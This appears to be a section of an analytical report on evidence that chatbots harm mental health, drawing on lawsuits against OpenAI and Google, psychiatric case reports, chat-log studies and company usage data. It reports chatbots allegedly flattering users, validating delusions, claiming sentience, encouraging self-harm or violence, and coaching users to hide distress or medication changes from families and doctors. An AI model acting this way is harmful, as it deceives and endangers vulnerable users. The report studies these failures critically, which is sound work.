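The eight accounts are also less independent than they seem. The memorandum attributes "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" to all eight, a phrase that had already appeared in the Raines' complaint, which the Tech Justice Law Project helped to write. The memorandum also lists a delusional disorder among Adam's injuries, although the complaint describes despair rather than delusions. The lawyers wanted one judge to handle all the cases, so they had good reason to stress what the cases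 had in common.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The alleged conversations took place in the weeks before the deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

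If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot agreed with him as he lost contact with other people. It also gave him reasons to fear the people closest to him, who were the most likely to question his beliefs.

The complaint from his estate mentions his vulnerabilities, including a divorce and alcohol abuse, and describes the delusional world as one he "was more than ready to believe". This resembles the interaction between vulnerability and sycophancy that Olisaeloka and colleagues proposed. The lawyers still claim that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT, which the log alone cannot prove or disprove.

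The bank acting as executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued it in federal court in December 2025. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one. He refused on April 13, 2026, because whether ChatGPT encouraged violence against someone else is a different question from whether it encouraged suicide. He did not rule on whether it had done either.

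### The suits of October and November 2026

Tech Justice Law (2026), as the project now calls itself, announced three more suits against OpenAI on October 16, 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15 and, according to his family, had no history of mental illness. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father described "a few conversations" over three months. If that is right, Mathias used the chatbot far less than Adam Raine did, and a system that flagged only long hours of use might have missed him.

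Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they became psychotic. Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27, alleging that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) does not report how long she asked for advice, so the harm may not have emerged slowly. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT. In a similar suit, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay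 care until he had a blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the suit, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which she used on a school laptop. They allege that over several months it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. She did not attempt suicide. Wilkins reports in *'Should Terrify All of Us'* that by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot. She once asked it how to stop her "addiction" to talking with it. She had noticed her own dependence and wanted to stop, which is more direct evidence than all but a few of the other suits offer. Google responded that it has long shown crisis-line information in its search results and has built the same protection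 into its AI search features.

| Person | Suit filed | Alleged length of use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | October 2024 | About ten months | Settlement in January 2026 |
| Adam Raine | August 2025 | About seven months | Part of the California proceeding |
| Seven users aged 17 to 48 | November 2025 | Not in the joint memorandum | Part of the California proceeding |
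| Stein-Erik Soelberg | December 2025 | At least several weeks | One suit in the California proceeding, one in federal court |
| Mathias Habib | October 2026 | Three months | Expected to join the California proceeding |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | October 2026 | Several months | Expected to join the California proceeding |
| Bowen Wan | October 2026 | Unclear | Newly filed |
| "Emma" | November 2026 | Several months | Newly filed |

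On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI in a single California proceeding. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, though juries may still hear the cases separately. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until the court system appointed a judge to run them. Tech Justice Law expected its new suits to join the proceeding in October 2026, and its announcement gave no trial date. Eight states had sued OpenAI separately two days before the announcement.

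### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The main claims in most of the suits against OpenAI are defective design, failure to warn, and negligence. A plaintiff can prove defective design without showing that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Failure to warn means that the company did not tell users about a danger it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time. Negligence means that the company did not take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable harm.

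For each claim, the plaintiffs also have to show that the fault was a substantial factor in the injury, though not necessarily the only cause. Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore don't defeat his parents' case by themselves, but they make it harder to show how much difference ChatGPT made.

Foreseeability also matters to OpenAI's defence, since a company has a better excuse if it could not have predicted how someone would misuse its product. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

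A company's own tests become evidence in these lawsuits. If it tested long conversations and found that safeguards weakened, it knew of the danger. If it tested only short ones, plaintiffs can argue that it could easily have discovered the danger. The Raines' lawyers make the second argument with figures from OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent one prompt at a time, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns.

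The drop is striking, although the longer conversations may also have contained harder requests. The drop also doesn't prove what OpenAI knew when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The lawyers allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week before that launch, but more weeks of the same single-prompt tests might have produced the same perfect score.

In later cases, it is harder for OpenAI to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, the day after Bowen Wan died. By then it had published the lower score, acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and faced at least eight lawsuits. None of this was specifically about epilepsy medication, but OpenAI could hardly claim it didn't know that GPT-4o sometimes gave dangerous advice.

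These rules give companies a reason not to study slow harms, because plaintiffs can use the resulting documents against them. A company that has not studied the harms can say that it did not know about them. The phrase "could have known" limits this excuse only if outsiders can show that a suitable test was practical at the time.

OpenAI also disputes that ChatGPT is a product, calling it "a software-based service" in the California proceeding. Strict liability for defective design applies to products but usually not to services. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made the same argument in the Florida shooting cases in October 2026. The Garcia ruling treated Character.AI as a product, but it does not bind California's courts.

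Even if ChatGPT counts as a product, its design is hard to define because no programmer wrote its replies. Plaintiffs have therefore challenged features that someone chose, such as memory that is on by default, human-like expressions of sympathy, and the lack of any automatic end to conversations about self-harm.

### Selection and missing comparisons

Lawyers look for clients with a serious injury, a chat log that will shock a jury and no other obvious cause for their problems, so the people in these lawsuits are not typical users. Someone like Mathias Habib, with no known history of illness, makes a stronger case than someone with years of psychiatric treatment. The lawsuits may therefore make harm to previously well people look more common than it is. They also leave out cases where a chatbot helped someone, such as by persuading them to call a friend.

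Looking only at cases that reach court can also hide harm. The Raines learned about Adam's conversations only because they searched his devices. Parents who can't unlock a phone, or never think to look, will not appear in court records. The number of people chatbots have harmed could therefore be higher or lower than the number of lawsuits, and the growth in lawsuits since 2024 partly reflects publicity.

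The larger problem is that the lawsuits have no comparison group. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide after months of heavy use even if chatbots had no effect. Suppose this would happen to 100 people in a year, and a chatbot prevented 30 of those deaths but caused 10 others. Lawyers could still find 80 families with distressing logs, and nothing in those logs would show that 30 other people had survived.

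Judging how a chatbot behaved doesn't require a comparison group. If it told Adam Raine, a suicidal boy, to keep his pain from his mother, as his parents allege, that reply was wrong whatever the suicide rate among users. The chat logs are good evidence of such failures and their order, but we can't tell from them what Adam would have done if the replies had been better.

Lawsuits could still produce better evidence, because judges can order companies to hand over records. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to give one user's chat logs to lawyers for a woman who accused him of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Internal test results, or anonymous data on similar users who came to no harm, would be far more valuable because they would provide the missing comparison. If more companies settle,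 as Character Technologies did, the public may never see those records.

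## Clinical reports and chat logs from people who developed delusions

### What counts as a delusion

Three of the people suing OpenAI say that ChatGPT caused them to develop a delusional disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. By this definition, someone who thinks her chatbot is conscious but changes her mind after reading an article about how it works was only mistaken. She would be much closer to a delusion if she decided that the article was part of a cover-up.

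Persecutory delusions are about being watched or harmed, while grandiose ones are about having special powers or a special mission. Psychosis is a broader term that also covers hallucinations, disorganised thought and trouble with everyday life. Many healthy people hold one or two strange beliefs. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that whether a delusion is a clinical matter depends on how much it preoccupies and distresses the person and how certain they are of it.

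"AI psychosis" is a label from the press, and no diagnostic manual lists it. In *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, Hudon and Stip (2025) use it only as a description and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom rather than an illness. A Psychiatric News podcast, however, discussed a preliminary proposal for a syndrome called AI-induced psychosis.

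Delusions linked to AI use have no diagnosis of their own. Doctors give these patients ordinary diagnoses, such as unspecified psychosis, so these cases can't be found by diagnosis alone. Researchers have to read doctors' notes, publish single cases or wait for people to come forward.

### From a warning to the first cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in August 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to report, but he had tried ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it was risky, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, says his editorial gave two reasons for concern, that the conversations seem real and that few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoid explanations.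 Users, and especially their relatives, then began writing to him with accounts that matched his warning.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes what was probably the first peer-reviewed clinical case. The patient, a medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD, came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. Live Science reports that the chatbot became more affirming during the night and mentioned "digital resurrection tools". Her doctors diagnosed unspecified psychosis. She had never been psychotic before, but UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* notes that she had several risk factors.

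Shah and Morrin (2026) trace the course of a British case from June 2026 in more detail in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked at length with GPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. His partner and a friend brought him to hospital after about a week.

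In the transcript, ChatGPT told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, but it also told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. This is a bad argument because people can ask whether they are manic while they are manic. He refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and said that advice from a chatbot had influenced him.

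Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks in hospital. His remaining symptoms cleared after a further six weeks in a private unit, during which he stopped taking the antipsychotic.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The patient's recovery doesn't identify the cause, because the drugs wore off, his sleep returned, he began medication, and he lost access to ChatGPT, all at about the same time. The transcript does show that the chatbot argued against the diagnosis while he was waiting for treatment.

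His illness developed quickly, in about a week, but he later wrote that he had trusted the chatbot because he had used it reliably at home and at work for several years. That trust may have built up slowly.

### Searching psychiatric records

In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) looked for such cases among patients who had not volunteered, by searching the records of a large Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. The records covered 54,000 patients, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The search included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost. Two of the researchers read every note and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Worsened delusions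 were the most common problem, with 11 cases.

These numbers don't give a reliable rate of harm. Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which is almost certainly too low, because doctors' notes mentioned chatbots for only about one patient in 430, and far more must have used one. Thirty-eight out of the 126 patients whose notes did mention chatbots is 30%, which is probably too high, because a doctor is more likely to write down that a patient uses ChatGPT when it seems to be causing trouble.

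Aarhus University's *New research* reports that clinical notes describing potentially harmful chatbot use became more common over time, and suggests that the known cases are a small fraction of the total. That may be right, but the number of notes would also rise if more patients used chatbots harmlessly, or if doctors had read about AI psychosis in the newspaper and started asking about it. The notes are good evidence that clinicians saw chatbots reinforcing delusions in people who were already ill. In line with this evidence, Østergaard urges caution for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

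### The 185 reports

The largest collection of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, 237 people filled in a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses the 185 reports that remained after researchers at King's College London removed duplicates and reports with too little detail. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

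Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 reports (55%) described delusions. The chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those 102 reports. Of the 102 people, 58 had grandiose beliefs and 35 had persecutory ones. The most common theme, in 47 reports, was that the AI was conscious.

The 50% figure is better read as a minimum, because many relatives never saw the chats and the form did not systematically ask about everything the researchers later coded. Only 3 of the 185 reports mentioned a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs, so most of the rest gave no information either way.

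Two clinicians rated each report, and a third decided where they differed. On whether delusions were present, the first two agreed on 70.8% of the reports, or 131 of them. Some agreement happens by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. Here kappa was 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39% of the reports. The raters achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond that.

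The third clinician therefore decided 54 of the 185 reports. Even if all 54 disputes had been about whether delusions were clearly present, a stricter or more lenient third clinician could not have moved the total below 48 or above 156. The plausible range is surely much narrower, but "about half" is a safer summary than 55.1%. Kappa was the same for whether the chatbot had validated the beliefs, but higher for grandiose (0.64) and persecutory (0.65) beliefs, so the coding behind the ratio of grandiose to persecutory beliefs is more reliable than the coding behind the total.

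Who wrote the report matters more for that ratio.

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20% | 46% |
| Persecutory beliefs | 18% | 26% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Chatbot validated the beliefs | 38% | 26% |

Among people describing themselves, grandiose and persecutory beliefs were almost equally common, at 19 reports to 17. Nearly all of the excess of grandiose beliefs came from reports by relatives and friends. The researchers suggest that the excess might reflect chatbots' flattery. It might also reflect what families notice, since a claim to have solved physics is more obvious to them than many other beliefs. People who still hold a grandiose belief also have little reason to report it as a harm.

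The study's median length of chatbot use was 12 months, based on only 64 reports, the middle half of which ranged from 5 to 24 months. This figure measures how long people had used a chatbot, not how long they used one before something went wrong. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users drifting into delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. Both findings could be true if people often use a chatbot uneventfully for months and then deteriorate quickly. A study that followed new users for a month would then miss most of the cases.

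### Nineteen people's chat logs

People who fill in a form describe their conversations from memory, but Moore and colleagues obtained the actual chat logs of 19 users who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Some came through the Human Line Project and others through journalists. Those with recorded dates spanned about one to three years. Where the model was known, most messages were exchanged with GPT-4o.

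One user began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another became convinced they had discovered a new branch of mathematics. A third believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels, or codes, for things that users and chatbots did, then cut the list to 28. The codes cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, delusional content, users' mental health, and responses to thoughts of suicide or violence. A Google language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well each code fitted, with the three previous messages as context.

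The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages according to one passage of the paper, and more than 80% according to another. In 37.5% of their messages, they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they claimed or implied that they were sentient. They often rephrased what the user had said, extended it a little, and then told the user how original it was. In the grey-car example, a chatbot doing this would present the man's remark about a number plate as a finding about surveillance and credit him with it.

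These percentages are probably too high. The researchers checked the language model against their own judgment on 280 randomly chosen messages. The model marked 49 as matches, but most of the human raters agreed on only 19 of those, and they found 6 that it missed. It therefore marked about twice as many matches as people did. Three users also sent or received more than half of all the messages, so totals for the whole collection mostly describe them.

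The researchers checked every flagged message about suicide or violence by hand, which makes those counts more reliable. After 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time. After 82 messages about violence, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. The 17% may be an error, because it matches the discouragement figure when rounded.

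### What changes in longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message, allowing for how far along it already was. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as it was after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

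Affection and claims of sentience may keep people talking, or people who have fallen in love with a chatbot may talk to it for hours whatever it says. The logs can't separate these explanations, but they do show that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the length of a conversation itself matters. It replayed parts of these logs to newer models and found that they failed to discourage self-harm more often when the replay included 350 earlier messages.

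Mehta and colleagues used the logs from 19 affected users to study how users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. The model includes the influence of the user and the chatbot on each other and on their own later messages. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user made the model fit the data far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988 against a significance threshold of about 8.

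Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest effect on average was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion and took about two and a half turns to halve. On this account, a user introduces a strange idea and the chatbot then keeps it going, largely by staying consistent with what it has already said. Training a chatbot to flatter less might therefore not be enough if it couldn't also back out of its earlier mistakes.

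These effects span a handful of messages, which might be ten minutes of chat. They can last longer only because new delusional messages keep renewing them. The model is therefore consistent with a build-up over weeks but doesn't measure one. It also can't rule out that a worsening illness was driving what both the person and the chatbot wrote.

### Cause, accelerant or subject matter

Clinicians disagree about what the chatbot contributes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* distinguishes several possible roles. A chatbot could bring on symptoms in someone who had none, amplify an illness that had already begun, help write the delusional story, or be only the subject of the delusion.

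People with psychosis have incorporated the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. In 1919, the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. The psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson have cited earlier delusions involving the media to argue that AI psychosis is not a new threat. If they are right, people who would once have believed that the radio was addressing them now believe that ChatGPT is, and the number of people who become ill stays the same.

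Hudon and Stip argue that a chatbot differs from older technology, such as radio, because it responds to users, mirrors their mood and develops their themes at any hour. Mehta and colleagues offer their result as evidence against the view that chatbots only echo their users. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they labelled what people wrote, not how ill they were. A chatbot's words would turn up in the user's next message even if the chatbot supplied only the subject matter of a delusion.

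Most clinicians who have reported cases take the middle position, that chatbots worsen an illness or trigger one in a vulnerable person. Østergaard says chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating grandiose delusions and paranoia. The Danish records support his claim for people already in psychiatric care, and Olisaeloka and colleagues extend the argument to vulnerable people more generally.

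Pierre's group at the University of California, San Francisco says its case shows that people with no history of psychosis can sometimes develop delusional thinking during immersive chatbot use. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. These statements are compatible. The woman had depression but no earlier psychosis, so her case counts both as new psychosis and as a worsening of existing mental illness.

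The same difficulty limits what the 185 reports can show about whether chatbots make healthy people ill. Raters coded 83 as a suspected first mental illness and 21 as the worsening of an old one, but agreement between raters on first illness was low (kappa 0.35, among the lowest in the study). The form for relatives and friends also never asked about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% reported a psychotic one.

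Current evidence best supports the middle position. Few of the published cases involve someone with no prior illness, drug use or other obvious vulnerability, and even those cases cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The view that chatbots supply only the content of delusions is hard to reconcile with a transcript in which a chatbot persuades a patient to reject his diagnosis, although he might have refused treatment anyway.

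### What self-selected reports can decide

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* describes its findings as preliminary signal detection. In drug safety, a signal is a cluster of reports that justifies a proper investigation, and these reports easily meet that standard. The chat logs, like those in the lawsuits, are also good evidence of how the chatbots behaved.

The clinical reports and chat logs can't be used to estimate a rate of harm, and like the lawsuits, they lack a comparison group. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their data on 19 users can't establish that flattery makes delusions more likely. The chatbots may have flattered users without delusions just as much. Researchers could check this cheaply by collecting logs from equally heavy users who stayed well and applying the same 28 codes. If the chatbots flattered both groups equally,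 differences between the users would become the more likely explanation for the delusions.

The sources also overlap. The Human Line Project supplied all 185 reports and some of the 19 logs, and its chief executive co-wrote the study of the reports. Moore and colleagues thank Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs against OpenAI, for helping connect them with participants. The same person could therefore appear in a lawsuit, a survey and a set of logs, so a reader could easily count one breakdown three times.

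Psychiatric records avoid the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, but what they contain depends on what doctors ask. Østergaard wants clinicians to discuss chatbot use with their patients. If every patient in a service like the Danish one answered a standard question about chatbot use on arrival, researchers could compare how users and non-users with the same diagnosis fared afterwards.

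## What companies' own usage data show

Court files and doctors' notes cover only people whose problems someone noticed. Chatbot companies also have their other users' conversations, and since March 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have published some measurements from this data. Because millions of chats are too many to read by hand, the companies use automated classifiers, which are models that label conversations, for example as showing signs of dependence.

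### Heavy voice users of ChatGPT

The first large study of this kind was *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. If one of these came back positive, narrower ones checked for details, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot was using a pet name. The researchers kept only the labels, not the conversations.

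The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to draw out more emotion than typing. They classed anyone who ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users on any day as a "power user" for the rest of the study. Power users set off every classifier more often than a random sample of voice users did.

Even within this group, a few people accounted for much of the emotional use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) individually analysed about 6,000 power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Most of them set off most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. The paper therefore warns that platform-wide averages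 can hide such people.

A survey partly supported the classifiers. Of the 4,076 people who replied, a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and they set off the classifiers more often. That comparison used only about 400 people, and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode had started on phones.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users for three months, which is the closest any company has come to publishing a measurement of slow-emerging harm. For each person with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that each classifier flagged, then fitted a straight line to those daily shares. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group of users.

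This is mildly reassuring, but people entered the study only once they were already heavy users. If the woman in the new city had joined in the week she reached three hours a night, the researchers would have missed the month it took her to get there. The rising lines are also hard to interpret, because with only a few weeks of uneven data, someone whose habits never change will often get a line that slopes upwards by chance. Where a rise was real, Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the person's life had caused it. Their separate trial with 981 participants was better suited to testing cause.

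### The weekly estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
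|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign and are counted in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people. The message figure for suicide uses a looser definition than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

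A weekly share is a prevalence, the proportion of people who show a sign during a period. It doesn't show how many people develop the problem for the first time, which is the incidence. If 1.2 million people show heightened attachment every week for a year, they could be the same people throughout, or a new 1.2 million each week, which would total about 62 million. The first pattern would suggest lasting dependence and the second might suggest little more than loneliness after a breakup, but OpenAI's figure would be 0.15% in both cases.

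Like the lawsuits, the share lacks a comparison group, so it can't show cause. Platformer points out that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Many people must bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, as they do other concerns. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the 12.6% covers thoughts over a year, while the ChatGPT share covers explicit signs of planning in messages within a week.

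Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new estimates within six months to a year, to show whether its changes to the model had reduced these numbers. A year later, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reported newer results, but these were scores for how models behave in tests, not estimates of how many people are in trouble. Even a new estimate might not show whether the changes worked, since OpenAI warned that later measurements may not be comparable with the first ones. For example, a fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean fewer attached users or a stricter classifier.

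OpenAI did publish figures on teenagers on October 7, 2026. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break. Here too the average can hide the heaviest users, and 2% of every million teenagers would be 20,000.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. This would be good evidence that the reminders work if far fewer teenagers stopped within five minutes when no reminder appeared, but The Korea Times doesn't give that comparison. It would also help to know how many of the teenagers who stopped were chatting again ten minutes later.

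### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that Claude was weakening people's grip on their own beliefs and choices. A chat log rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly rated each conversation's potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. A chatbot that confirmed that the man in the grey car was a spy would get the worst rating.
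- **Value-judgment distortion:** the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. The new manager might ask whether her colleague is a bad person and accept the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express his own values, for example by sending his girlfriend a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

The sample was 1,499,397 random conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as ordinary coding, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was less common, but appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable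 user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

These rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A companion app whose model behaved exactly like Claude would probably have a much higher overall rate.

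In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the problem got worse as the conversation went on. Typically the user asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. Dohnány and colleagues described this feedback loop, and here it appeared in ordinary use rather than in a simulation or a lawsuit. The other two distortions more often stayed at the same level, as users kept coming back for more verdicts or scripts.

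Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something they recognised as contrary to their values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and say so.

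The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these for longer than ordinary chats. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It increased sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics.

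The new models may not have caused the increase. It took several months, whereas a change in a model's behaviour should appear almost at once. The people who click the feedback buttons may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer plain errors, fewer people have broken code to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, for all three distortions. They also liked conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false, but gave low ratings to those in which they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. People seem to give low ratings when they notice a harm, and someone who has just accepted a delusion doesn't notice it. This fits Dohnány and colleagues' warning about training models to win a thumbs-up.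 Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score replies during training, and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

### How classifier errors distort small percentages

All these figures describe rare events, and even a very accurate classifier does badly when it searches for something rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 shows real signs of a delusion. A classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of the real cases, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of the rest. In a million conversations, it gives these results:

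| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real signs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No real signs | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations are real cases, so about 8% of the classifier's flags are correct. Counting every flag as a case would give a rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate.

A company can correct the total if it knows how often its classifier errs:

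true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

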